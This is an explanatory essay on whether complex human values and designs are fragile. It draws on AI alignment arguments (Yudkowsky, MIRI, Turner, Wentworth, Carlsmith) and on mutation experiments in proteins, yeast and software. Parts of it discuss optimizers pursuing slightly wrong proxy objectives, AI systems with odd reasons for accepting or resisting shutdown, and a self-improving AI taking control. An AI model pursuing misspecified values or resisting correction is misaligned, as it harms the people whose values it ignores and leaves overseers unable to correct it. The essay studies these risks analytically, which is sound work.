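# Whether complex values and designs are fragile

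## What it means for a value or a design to be fragile

A design or a set of values is fragile if it fails, or loses most of its worth, when a small part of it changes. One mistyped character can keep a computer program from running. Many single-letter changes in a genome have no visible effect, but a few are lethal. Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that human values are fragile, so that if a very powerful system pursued values slightly different from human ones, the resulting future would contain almost nothing of worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave the claim its best-known form in a 2009 essay. Whether the claim is true matters because it affects how closely the makers of such a system would have to match human values. Matching them exactly looks close to hopeless, while matching them roughly would be a more familiar kind of engineering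 problem.

People on both sides have often called values and designs "fragile" without saying what changes, by how much, or what happens afterwards. Some of the disagreement goes away once they specify these things.

### A request for a bike

*Value is Complex and Fragile*, an online essay on AI risk, describes a misunderstanding between a man named Niel and his virtual assistant in India. He asked her to find him a bike he could buy that day, and she sent him bikes for sale all over the world. He said it had to be in Oxford, and she sent a long list of Oxford bikes, most of them expensive. He asked for a cheap one and got children's bikes. He asked for a cheap one to fit a grown man and got bikes in need of repair.

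Niel's message is a *specification*, the information that determines what a design is or what a system aims at. An organism's specification is its genome, and a trained AI model's is its set of learned weights. Niel's *value system* is much larger than any of his messages. It includes everything he cares about for its own sake, how much weight he gives each part, and how the parts interact. He probably wants a bike only for the sake of things in that system, such as his freedom or his friends' company. Because he cares about those things, a bike without brakes is a bad answer to his request, even though he never mentioned brakes.

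Economists and AI researchers often model values with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. Suppose somebody turned Niel's third message into a rule that scores a bike on sale in Oxford today at minus its price in pounds, and anything else at minus a million. A sound adult bike at £120 scores −120 and a child's bike at £5 scores −5, so the child's bike wins. The rule is a *proxy objective*, one that a system pursues in place of the true objective. The *regret* is the true value that Niel loses because the search followed the proxy.

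How much he loses depends on how thorough the search is. *Optimization* is the search for outcomes with higher scores. Someone who picked the cheapest of three bikes advertised by one good shop would probably get a usable one, even under this bad rule. A program that ranked every advertisement in the city would find the one for £5, which would probably be unusable.

### Complexity and fragility

Niel sent four messages listing his wishes and had still not finished, which shows that his wishes are complex. How much a gap in the list would harm him is a separate question. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) also treats these as two separate theses. It summarizes the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Complexity of value* is the thesis that human values have no short description,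 even after people have reflected on them as well as they could. In MIRI's technical sense, this means that the shortest computer program that would produce those values is long. *Fragility of value* is the thesis that strong optimization for slightly wrong values yields a future with almost no value.

*Complexity of value*, a reference article on the topic, compares doing what is good with finding the truth. If developers build an AI to reach correct answers on many different problems, it should learn a common core of method that it can apply to new kinds of problems. If what is good has no such simple core, an AI that developers have honed to do the right thing on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on D. This gives a reason to expect errors but leaves open how serious those errors would be.

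A long random password that guards nothing is complex but not fragile. No description of it is much shorter than the password itself, yet its owner can change any or all of its characters without losing anything. A four-digit door code is simple but fragile. Only 10,000 such codes exist, and 0000 is about as easy to describe as a code can be, but 0001 won't open a door set to 0000.

Together, the complexity and fragility theses imply that a value system is harder to get right than either thesis implies alone. Suppose that a more complex value system has more parts, and that a designer gets each part right with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. If the system is fragile, so that one wrong part ruins it, the designer succeeds about 90% of the time with ten parts, about 37% with a hundred, and about once in 23,000 attempts with a thousand. If it is not fragile, a thousand-part system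 with ten mistakes might be worth 99% as much as the original.

### Nine digits out of ten

MIRI argues by analogy that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to him. Writers on the subject have repeated the analogy ever since.

This is plainly true of telephone numbers. A ten-digit number has 90 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one digit (ten positions, nine wrong digits for each), and anyone who answers at one of them is a stranger. Telephone companies assign numbers without regard to people's character, but the assignment is not completely arbitrary. Where numbers begin with an area code, a wrong last digit usually reaches someone in the friend's own district, while a wrong digit in the area code usually reaches someone in another district.

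Map coordinates are tolerant of errors in their trailing digits, which move a point only a short distance. The centre of Oxford lies at about 51.7520° north, 1.2577° west. Changing the last digit of the latitude by one moves the point about 11 metres, while changing the first digit from 5 to 6 moves it about 1,100 kilometres, into the sea north of Shetland. Both errors involve one digit, so the number of wrong digits is a poor guide to the size of the error. *On the digit game*, an essay about a toy model in which someone estimates a number one decimal digit at a time, gives as its obvious result that the leading digits matter most.

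The contrast between map coordinates and phone numbers comes from the encoding, the rule that ties each specification to the thing it picks out, and has little to do with people or places themselves. If a cartographer numbered every spot on earth in random order, an error in the last digit would send a traveller far from the intended place. A telephone company could also give similar people adjacent numbers, so that a caller who got the last digit wrong would reach someone much like the friend they meant to call.

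The analogy illustrates the thesis but doesn't support it, because the dispute is about whether a value system is more like the telephone number or the coordinates. MIRI needs a separate argument for its answer. Its main example is an imagined species that shares almost all human values but gets bored much less easily, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience.

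### Fragility as a measure of sensitivity

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks of fragility as a measure of sensitivity. It is how much better or worse the final outcome gets, by human standards, when someone changes the starting conditions in a particular way and a particular process then runs. He drew this more general lesson from an argument among his colleagues over whether value is fragile, in which they treated fragility as a property that value either has or lacks.

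On this reading, anyone who claims fragility has to specify four things. The first is the *perturbation*, a change made to a specification to see how the result responds. The second is a *distance measure*, a rule for how far apart two specifications are, which is needed to decide which changes count as small. The third is the *dynamics*, the process that leads from a specification to an outcome, including how hard the system optimizes and whether others can intervene. The fourth is the standard for judging the loss. Let *s* be the intended specification, *s′* the altered one, *D* the dynamics, so that *D(s)* is the outcome of *s*, and *V* the standard of value, with zero for a worthless future. The loss is *V(D(s)) − V(D(s′))*. Value is fragile if this loss is nearly all of *V(D(s))* even though the distance between *s* and *s′* is small.

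The formula leaves open whether every small change has to be ruinous or only some. According to *Value is Complex and Fragile*, more than one possible blow would shatter all value, though not every blow would. So some errors would be disastrous, but a designer who errs at random might make none of them.

Whether value counts as fragile can depend on what is varied. MIRI calls value fragile, but says in the same summary that small variations in good intentions may not matter much. It has in mind an AI that works out what is right by modelling people's decisions and idealizing them, rather than by following a list of the programmers' good ideas. If two projects built such an AI correctly, and one had researchers who were 20% kinder, MIRI would still hope for results of about equal value. Value would then be fragile to changes in the goal system but fairly robust to differences in the character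 of the people who built it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the fragility of value from the fragility of *corrigibility*, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. The best future according to a slightly wrong utility function may be worthless to humans, but it does not follow that a system with slightly odd reasons for accepting shutdown will resist it when it matters. Carlsmith had seen arguments that value is fragile, which he considered fairly under-developed, but no comparable arguments that corrigibility is.

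Turner illustrates the role of dynamics by placing the same flawed representation of human values in two different machines. One is a superintelligent maximizer. The other is a quantilizer, a milder optimizer that picks at random from among the better-scoring options. The same error would probably do less damage in the quantilizer. The dynamics also include society. Turner suggests that if recommender systems had arrived in a world that already managed the effects of machine learning well, people might have given them less of their attention, and flaws in how companies trained those systems would have mattered less. Dynamics limited the harm to Niel too. His assistant sent him lists, so each omission meant he had to send one more message. If she had bought the top bike on the list with no right of return, the same omission would have cost him the price of a bike.

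The standard of loss is the easiest of the four to overlook. A future could fall far short of the best possible one and still be much better than the present. Katja Grace, the researcher whose doubts had started the argument, made roughly this point when she suggested that a somewhat misaligned AI might bring about a future that people would recognise as wonderful, even if they could have imagined a better one given thousands of years to think about it. It also matters whose standard applies. Carlsmith notes that somebody who cares above all about preventing suffering can be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks.

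### Distance or dynamics

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed putting most of this context into the distance measure. He pointed out that there is no ready-made measure of distance between value systems. Two descriptions of a good future that seem nearly the same to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and two that seem very different may be close together. Wentworth was confident that value does not tolerate small errors under many of the simple measures a mathematician might write down, though it might well tolerate errors that people would consider small.

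He deliberately left the dynamics out. In his view, asking whether value is fragile is useful only if someone can answer the question once and others can reuse the answer in many different stories about how AI develops. So he would ask under which distance measures value is fragile, and choose the measure separately for each story. If a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes control, the relevant notion of similarity is probably the one built into that AI's picture of the world. If AI-run companies come to dominate the economy, outcomes with similar profits might count as similar, no matter how different they would be to live in.

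Turner found the question useful but doubted that distance alone could determine the loss. He considers a change to one variable, such as one agent's utility function, and treats everything else as part of the dynamics. Replacing the maximizer with a quantilizer, or changing the society around it, changes the loss even though the altered utility function is just as far from the true one.

Each of them is right about some measures of distance. If a proxy's score stays within a small margin ε of the true utility at every possible outcome, then even a perfect maximizer loses at most 2ε, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, as Wentworth wants. A measure that averages the error over familiar outcomes gives no such guarantee. Two utility functions can be close by that measure and still disagree wildly about some unfamiliar outcomes, and whether the system ever reaches those outcomes depends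 on the dynamics.

The two ended up fairly near each other, with a version in which the dynamics return as constraints on the states of the world that the system can reach. Wentworth sketched a toy model of it. Start from the best state of the world, *w*, and approximate the true utility close by:

*u(w + δ) ≈ u(w) + ½ δᵀHδ*

Here *δ* is a small shift in the state of the world, and *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of *u*, measures how sharply utility curves in each direction. The slope does not appear because it is zero at a smooth peak. A shift of one unit lowers utility by 0.005 along a direction in which *H* has the eigenvalue −0.01, and by 50 along one with the eigenvalue −100. A mistake in the system's utility function therefore does little harm if the constraints let the system move only along the flat directions, but it can be ruinous if the system can move along a steep one.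 Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. One is surely that the approximation holds only close to the best state, and the futures that worry Yudkowsky are far from it.

### Fragility and failure to converge

So far this section has assumed that the two value systems differ. Some people who doubt that a slightly misaligned AI would be a catastrophe also suspect that similar agents, given enough time to think, would come to agree. Carlsmith separates this question from fragility. He starts from an agent's *values on reflection*, which are the values it would endorse after adequate thought and information. He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value to the other. The claim that agents fail to converge is about the earlier step of reflection.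 It holds that agents who begin with slightly different preferences and convictions will endorse at least somewhat different values once they have reflected.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. A wide range of starting psychologies might lead to the same value system, even if any two value systems that did differ would lead to wildly different futures. Or two sisters might start and end with slightly different ideas of fairness, and each be happy to live in the other's ideal world.

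If both claims hold, almost any other person's ideal future would be nearly worthless to you, not just an AI's. Carlsmith observes that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility imply this for different people, and even for one person at different times. He therefore asks what sets AI apart, and answers that AI systems differ psychologically from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

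The worry does not strictly depend on reflection. If an AI fills the universe with paperclips when on reflection it would have chosen staples, humans are no better off because the AI made a mistake by its own standards. Carlsmith therefore also offers a definition that compares any two slightly different value systems, whether or not anyone has reflected on them. But the distinction between reflected and unreflected values matters in practice to people who build AI systems. Even if values are fragile, an AI with somewhat mistaken values could still arrive at the right ones if reflection converges and the AI reflects before it optimizes.

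## How complex adaptations and designs respond to small changes

Biologists and programmers have randomly altered proteins, yeast and software many times and checked how well the results still worked. Geneticists have had a mathematical model of this kind of experiment since 1930. If complexity alone made things fragile, we should see it in these cases. No one has run a comparable experiment on human value systems.

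### Fisher's geometric model

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, pictured an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each of its *n* traits, such as the length of a bone. Another point represents the best combination of traits for the organism's surroundings, and the organism sits at some distance *z* from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, usually changing many traits at once. The mutation helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point. Fisher worked out the chance that a mutation of a given size helps, but *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that he did not discuss how likely mutations of each size are.

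Let *θ* be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the best point. By the law of cosines, the new distance *z′* satisfies

*z′² = z² + r² − 2zr cos θ*

so the mutation helps if cos *θ* is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given line, and cos *θ* clusters around zero with a typical spread of 1/√*n*. The chance of improvement is therefore about

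*1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

If an organism is at distance *z* = 1 from the best point and every mutation has size *r* = 0.1, the chance that a mutation helps is about 0.31 with 100 traits, 0.057 with 1,000, and 3 in 10 million with 10,000. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* explains that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly when the best point stays still, which biologists call the "cost of complexity". According to *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016), a mutation needs *r* to be around *z*/√*n* to have much chance of helping, where *n* is the number of traits. For the organism with 10,000 traits, that is 0.01. Smaller mutations are more likely to help, but the chance never exceeds one half.

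These numbers make complex organisms look fragile because they measure how often a mutation helps, not how much it hurts. Since cos *θ* averages zero, the average of *z′²* is exactly *z² + r²*, and the expected new distance is about √(*z² + r²*). In the example that is √1.01, or about 1.005. With 10,000 traits, almost every mutation ends within 0.002 of that figure. So a mutation of this size practically never helps, but it leaves the organism only about half a percent further from the best point. Without selection the damage adds up, and after a hundred such mutations the distance is about 1.41.

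This reassuring result depends on *r* staying fixed as *n* grows. If a mutation shifts each trait by about 0.01, then *r* is 0.1 for an organism with 100 traits but 1 for one with 10,000, and a single mutation moves the more complex organism's distance from the optimum from 1 to 1.41. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* describes the version with fixed *r* as closer to what Fisher wrote but apparently less well supported by evidence.

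The effect of a small change also depends on how steeply fitness falls with distance from the best point. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* uses a parameter *k* for this. When *k* is 2, fitness declines gradually. When *k* is large, the best point is in the middle of a plateau with a sudden drop on all sides. Suppose fitness is *e* to the power −*zᵏ*, where *z* is the distance from the best point. Moving from a distance of 1 to 1.005 then reduces fitness by about 1% if *k* is 2, and by about 82% if *k* is 200. With *k* at 200, a mutation of the same size would barely affect an organism that started at 0.9, because the organism would still be on the plateau.

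All these versions assume what *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* calls a smooth single-peak model, in which there is one best combination and fitness slopes down from it in every direction, without holes or cliffs. So anyone who uses Fisher's model to argue that small changes are nearly harmless has already assumed most of that conclusion.

Unlike points in space, genomes also have a smallest possible change, which is one letter. *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) extends Fisher's approach to strings of letters for a similar reason, and warns that in practice people usually don't know how far they are from the best string. Suppose a protein has 300 positions, with 20 possible amino acids at each, and differs from the best sequence at ten positions. One random substitution corrects an error about once in 570 tries and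 introduces a new one about 97% of the time. No smaller change is available that would bring those odds closer to even. Only experiments can show how much harm the new error does.

### Random changes to proteins and genes

Guo, Choe and Loeb (2004), in *Protein tolerance to random amino acid change*, estimated the chance that one random amino-acid change inactivates a human DNA-repair enzyme. They made three collections of about 100,000 mutants each, averaging 2.2, 4.6 and 6.2 changes per protein, and put each collection through a harsh selection that only working enzymes survived. From the share of survivors, they calculated that the chance was 34%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. They got similar figures when they reanalysed other groups' data on quite different proteins.

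So about two-thirds of changes leave the enzyme working. If the changes act independently, it still works after five of them about 12.5% of the time, and after ten about 1.6%. In *Thermodynamic prediction of protein neutrality*, Bloom, Silberg and colleagues (2005) derived the same kind of exponential decline from the physics of folding. They also predicted that a protein with extra stability would tolerate the first few changes better than this pattern implies.

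A made-up example illustrates the exception. A protein flips between its folded, working shape and an unfolded one. Suppose the folded shape is more stable by 3 kilocalories per mole, and each mutation reduces that margin by 1. At body temperature, the protein starts out folded about 99% of the time. This falls to 96% after one mutation, 84% after two, 50% after three and 16% after four. Each mutation reduces the margin by the same amount, but the first lowers the time spent folded by about three percentage points and the fourth lowers it by 34. Someone who tested only single mutations would therefore think the protein was very robust.

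In *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) systematically tested small changes to domains, the sections of a protein that fold on their own. They tried to replace every amino acid in more than 1,200 domains with each of the other 19, and after strict quality filters they had measurements for 563,534 variants in 522 domains, nearly all of them human. They fused each variant to a fragment of an enzyme that yeast cells need, so that cells with more intact protein grew faster, and then sequenced the cells to see which variants had become rarer. Changes in the buried core of a domain did more harm than changes on its surface, and proline, a rigid amino acid, was the most harmful substitute.

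Doctors had already classified some of the variants. Of the 621 that cause disease or probably do, 61% measurably destabilized the domain, as did 40% of the 322 that are harmless or probably harmless. Evidently people can often live with a somewhat degraded part. The assay detected no destabilization in the other 39% of the disease variants. Many mutations that cause Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of brain development, leave the affected protein domain stable, so the cell has plenty of properly folded protein, but the protein can't do its job. These mutations seem to cluster where the domain binds DNA, though the numbers are small.

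For this reason, the survey does not give a single tolerance rate to compare with the 34%. Beltran and colleagues measured how much of each domain was present in the cell, which only partly determines whether it works. They also studied the domains in isolation from their full proteins and had to exclude many that gave a poor signal.

Yeast also usually survives the deletion of a whole gene, a far bigger change than swapping one amino acid. More than two decades ago, a consortium of laboratories deleted nearly every gene of baker's yeast, one gene per strain. According to *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, the cells can survive without any one of about 5,000 genes, while about 1,000 genes, roughly one in six, are essential. *From sequence to function* lists 1,033 essential genes in one standard laboratory strain.

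But yeast can live easily in a laboratory dish full of nutrients. *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering* describes how researchers also grew the deletion strains on minimal food, in high salt and on galactose instead of ordinary sugar, to find the genes that yeast needs to grow well there. Yeast may need a gene in some conditions but not in others. Genes can also compensate for one another's loss, so a cell may survive losing either of two genes but die if it loses both. To map such dependencies, geneticists have built some 23 million yeast strains, each with two altered genes. The figure of one in six covers only the loss of single genes in comfortable conditions.

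### Random edits to software

Programs often still pass all their tests after a small random change, despite their reputation for being much more brittle than organisms. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made single random edits to 22 programs, 14 of them in everyday use. Each edit copied a statement to another place, deleted a statement, or swapped two statements. They also made these kinds of edits to the lower-level instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. On average, 36.8% of the altered versions still passed every test, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program.

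An edit that breaks a function will look harmless if nothing tests that function, so poor tests could inflate these results. Schulte and colleagues edited only code that the tests ran, and they counted variants that compiled to identical instructions only once. They also compared programs with tests of different quality. Four small sorting programs, whose tests exercised every line, tolerated 26.7% of edits. Four research benchmarks, most with thousands of tests each, tolerated 29.8%. The everyday programs, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code on average, tolerated 43.7%. Poor tests probably explain some of that last figure, but more than a quarter of the edits were harmless even in the thoroughly tested programs.

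Researchers also read 35 altered versions of one sorting program that had all passed its tests, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed an internal variable without affecting the result, and six did unnecessary work. There are many ways to write a correct sorting program, and a random edit sometimes turns one into another.

Schulte's edits to source code moved whole, legal statements around, so these results are consistent with the common experience that a missing bracket can break a program. A mistyped character often produces something that the computer can't read at all. The two kinds of edit are small under different distance measures, and a program can be fairly robust under one and very fragile under the other.

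In another experiment, Schulte and colleagues took a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and made one random edit after another, keeping each edit only if the program still passed its tests. After 250 edits it still sorted. Only 26% of single edits to this program were harmless. If edits act independently, making ten in a row without testing would leave a working program about once in 700,000 attempts. The program could change so much and still work because each edit was checked with a reliable test.

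*A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the basic experiment with a different tool and programming language, and confirmed that software tolerates a good share of random changes. It also found that some kinds of statement and some regions of code tolerate changes much better than others. Beltran's team saw the same kind of difference between the cores and surfaces of proteins.

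### Why some changes matter so much more than others

In Fisher's model, only the distance from the best point matters, not the direction. Real systems tend to be extremely sensitive to changes in a few directions and barely affected by changes in the rest. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined this in 17 mathematical models of processes in living cells. Such a model may contain dozens of parameters, such as the speeds of chemical reactions, that biologists have never measured precisely. When researchers fitted all the parameters to data together, they could get precise predictions even though the individual parameters remained very uncertain.

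That can happen because behaviour often depends on combinations of parameters. If a cell makes a protein at rate *p* and breaks down a fraction *b* of it every hour, the amount settles at *p*/*b*. Doubling both *p* and *b* leaves this amount unchanged, while doubling only *p* doubles it. *Identification of neutral biochemical network models from time series data* explains that modellers call combinations with a large effect on the system's behaviour "stiff" and those with hardly any effect "sloppy". They correspond to the large and small eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives, the same device that John Wentworth used in his toy model of value.

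Suppose a system has ten parameters, and the eigenvalues run from 1 down to one billionth, each a tenth of the one before. A shift of one unit causes a loss of 0.5 in the stiffest direction and almost none in the sloppiest. In a random direction the average loss is 0.056, about a ninth of the worst case, and nearly all of it comes from the small part of the shift that points along the stiff direction. Random testing therefore gives a poor idea of the worst that a small change can do. Adding sloppy parameters lowers the average loss but leaves the worst case unchanged, so a more complex system of this sort looks more robust under random testing.

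Modellers have used Gutenkunst's result to justify building large models without knowing every rate. In late 2025, *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism* did so for a model of iron in a yeast cell. But the result is about models of cells and the outputs the modellers chose to look at. *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* reports that the work drew much attention among systems biologists and also some misconceptions.

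Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle offered a different explanation, which they called highly optimized tolerance. They argued that when engineers or natural selection tune a design against the disturbances it regularly meets, it becomes robust to those disturbances but fragile to rare or novel ones and to flaws in the design itself. One of their examples was the Boeing 777, which copes with turbulence, uneven cargo and ageing materials but could in principle crash because of tiny alterations to a few computer chips.

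A design tuned to expected hazards can be fragile to unexpected ones and to small flaws, as a simplified version of an existing model of a forest with firebreaks shows. Suppose a forester has a row of 100 sites with a tree on each and clears four of them as firebreaks. She expects sparks only from a campsite beside the first 20 sites, so she clears sites 5, 10, 15 and 20. A spark from the campsite now burns at most four trees, but lightning at the far end of the row burns 80. Had she spaced the breaks evenly, at sites 20, 40, 60 and 80, any fire would have burned 19 or 20. Her tuned forest is also more sensitive to a flaw she might easily miss. If a tree grows back on site 20, a campsite spark next to it burns 85 trees instead of four. The same regrowth in the evenly spaced forest raises the loss from 19 trees to 39.

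Sloppiness and optimized tolerance are compatible, and neither holds for all complex things. A forester who didn't know where sparks were likely would have no reason to cluster firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle's work gives a reason to ask which disturbances a design has already faced. The same question applies to yeast genes that look dispensable on rich food, since wild yeast has to survive much harsher conditions than those in a laboratory dish.

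### Irreducible complexity

In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the American biochemist Michael Behe based a well-known argument about evolution on systems of several well-matched parts that work together and stop working if any one part is missing. He called such systems irreducibly complex. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which catches no mice at all if the spring, hammer, catch, holding bar or platform is missing. His biological examples included the flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim.

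Natural selection builds a complicated organ by keeping one useful change after another. A flagellum that lacks a part doesn't swim, so Behe concluded that it could not have evolved through gradual improvements to swimming. He accepted that a system might arise indirectly, but thought this less likely the more parts it has.

Behe's premise is about what happens when somebody removes a part today, and his conclusion is about the order in which the parts arrived. Those are different things. A part may be merely helpful when it first appears and become essential later, once other parts have come to rely on it. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1918. A part may also have done some other job before, or the system may once have had a support that it no longer needs. A stone arch falls down if someone pulls out a stone, and yet masons put arches up one stone at a time, on a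 wooden frame that they take away afterwards. (This mutual dependence of parts is also one reason to expect complex adaptations to be nearly universal within a species.)

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami, 2003) showed complex functions evolving in Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations on numbers, and harder operations earned more. The hardest, "equals", compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers replaced the instructions in the successful programs with blanks, one at a time, and found many instructions whose loss alone eliminated the operation. Yet the first programs to perform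 it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.

In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded "equals" but none of the simpler operations, and "equals" never evolved. A defender of Behe can fairly object that the researchers supplied the intermediate rewards and that nature may not. The experiment can't show that useful intermediates existed for the flagellum, and biologists have to establish that case by case. But the programs that evolved "equals" step by step do break when a part is removed, so they are a counterexample to the inference that anything that breaks this way can't be reached step by step. Lenski's team also found that no particular intermediate was essential, and that some mutations along the way were harmful when they occurred.

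Behe and David Snoke later modeled how new features originate in duplicated genes. According to TalkDesign, a website that criticizes intelligent design, their model assumes that a protein needs several changes before natural selection can preserve the new feature. If that is true of a real protein, the feature is hard to evolve. But removing pieces from the finished protein can't show whether it is true, because that depends on the intermediate proteins.

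The reply to Behe does not contradict his observation about missing parts. Human values may well have developed gradually, over a long evolutionary and cultural history, with every stage good enough for the people who lived with it, and yet they might not be worth having if one part were removed.

### From designs to values

The experiments count against any argument that infers fragility from complexity alone. Two out of three random changes left an enzyme working, and an enzyme is complicated by most people's standards. Working enzymes could still be extremely rare among all possible chains of amino acids. Functional information measures that rarity, which matters more to someone who has to find a design from scratch than to someone who already has one that nearly works.

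Failure is harder to define when the thing being altered is a set of values. The biologists and programmers above judged altered designs by a fixed standard, such as whether the cell grew or the numbers came out sorted. Most of their failures were also self-limiting, since a dead yeast cell does nothing more. But a capable agent can keep all its abilities when its values are altered, and it will then pursue the new aim as competently as it pursued the old one. The Rett mutations are the closest parallel here, because the protein passes a test of whether it is intact but fails to do what the body needs it for.

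The experiments also altered a design and then measured the result, whereas a system that optimizes for altered values keeps changing the design. Fisher's model can represent this if the mutation shifts the target instead of the organism. An optimizer that reaches a target at distance *r* from the best point ends up that far away however many traits there are. If *r* is 0.1, it has done far better than the organism that began at distance 1. On a smooth single peak, then, slightly wrong values would be a minor problem even under perfect optimization. The claim that value is fragile therefore requires either a landscape of value with a different shape or errors of a different kind. Leaving a trait out of the target altogether would be one such error, because nothing would then hold that trait in place while the optimizer improved the others.

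Schulte's sorting program survived 250 edits because a good test caught each bad one. Probably no one has such a test for values. People can often tell when a machine has done something they dislike, but this test is more like the weaker test suites than the thorough ones, and they may not be able to apply it until the harm is done.

Carlson and Doyle's idea that systems designed to withstand familiar disturbances can be fragile to unfamiliar ones probably transfers best to values. Human societies have long experience with people whose values differ somewhat from their neighbours', and their courts, customs, markets and elections keep most of these differences from doing much damage. This is evidence that societies are robust to the sort of variation found among humans. But if, as Carlsmith argues, AI systems differ psychologically from people far more than people differ from one another,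 this experience may be a poor guide to how societies would cope with AI systems.

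## How much information a design or a value system requires

An enzyme can be complicated and still work after most small changes, so the complexity of human values does not settle whether they are fragile. Complexity still matters because an AI system must acquire the information in human values to pursue them, and more information means more chances for mistakes. Mathematicians, biologists and AI theorists measure information differently, and an object that scores high on one measure can score low on another.

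### Description length

An object's *description length*, which mathematicians also call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The first million digits of pi have a small description length, because a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. There are over a thousand times as many possible records as there are programs more than ten bits shorter than a record, and each program produces at most one record, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program that short.

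Complexity of value is a claim about how long a description of human values has to be. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, simple rules can compress much of human behaviour, since the desire to survive explains many everyday actions by itself. But people care about much more than survival.

The length of the shortest program that describes an object depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that somebody could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for any chosen object, such as a full account of human values. Switching between two languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That amount is negligible for long enough objects, but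 it can be arbitrarily large for some pairs of languages, so it may not be negligible for human values, which have a finite length. The claim that values are complex therefore has to mean that describing them takes a long program in any reasonable language, and theorists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

No program can calculate the description length of every object. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order, calculates the description length of each, and prints the first one whose description length exceeds a million bits. If this second program were ten thousand bits long, it would be a ten-thousand-bit description of a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

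A short program that produces an object shows that the object is simple, but it is much harder to show that an object is complex. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds that limit. The case for complex values therefore rests on the failure of simple theories, which is decent evidence but not proof. Philosophers have proposed many short accounts of what is good, such as the greatest total pleasure, and most people find that each one omits something they care about.

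The *conditional* description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it when the program can also read some other object. A novel of 500,000 characters has a large description length, but an edition with one misprint takes only about 24 bits to describe to someone who has a correct copy, 19 for the position and 5 for the wrong letter. This version is more useful to people who build AI systems, because they only need to supply the information a system lacks. A model that has learned a lot about people from their writing might need comparatively little.

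### Functional information

Biologists often care about how hard it is to find something that does a certain job, and any of a huge number of objects may do it. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, developed a measure for this that the biologist Jack Szostak had introduced in 2003. The *functional information* needed to do a job to degree *E* is

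*I(E) = −log₂ F(E)*

where *F(E)* is the share of all possible configurations that do the job at least that well. Each time the share halves, the functional information rises by one bit.

Hazen and colleagues' first example is a ten-letter message telling the fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might some misspelled messages. They guess that about 1,000 of the 141 trillion possible ten-letter strings would bring a quick response. That is one in 141 billion, or about 37 bits (the paper gives 36).

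A laboratory experiment on proteins happens to give the same figure. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, tested how often a random protein does something useful, in this case binding to ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells. They attached each protein to the strand of RNA that encodes it, so that they could copy whichever proteins stuck to ATP. They started with 6 trillion proteins, each containing 80 random amino acids, and found four new ATP-binding proteins. Four in 6 trillion is one in 1.5 trillion, but the selection process loses some proteins that work, so they estimated the true share at roughly 1 in 10¹¹. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is 36.5, or about 37 bits.

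Specifying one particular chain of 80 amino acids takes about 346 bits, because there are 20 possibilities at each position. If 1 in 10¹¹ chains binds ATP, specifying any chain that does takes only about 37 bits, because about 10⁹³ chains would work.

The amount of information required also depends on how good a result someone wants. In a study of RNA molecules that bind to GTP, a relative of ATP, James Carothers and colleagues found that binding ten times as strongly took about ten more bits, which means that such molecules were about a thousand times rarer. Presumably, specifying a future that people would find acceptable likewise takes less information than specifying the best one possible.

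Calculating functional information exactly requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each performs. Hazen and colleagues came close with Avida, the virtual world of self-copying programs in which Lenski's team evolved "equals". They generated 10 million random programs and found that about one in a thousand could perform at least one logical or arithmetic operation, so that ability requires about 10 bits of functional information. Nobody can sample possible value systems this way, and anyone who could would still need a standard for scoring them.

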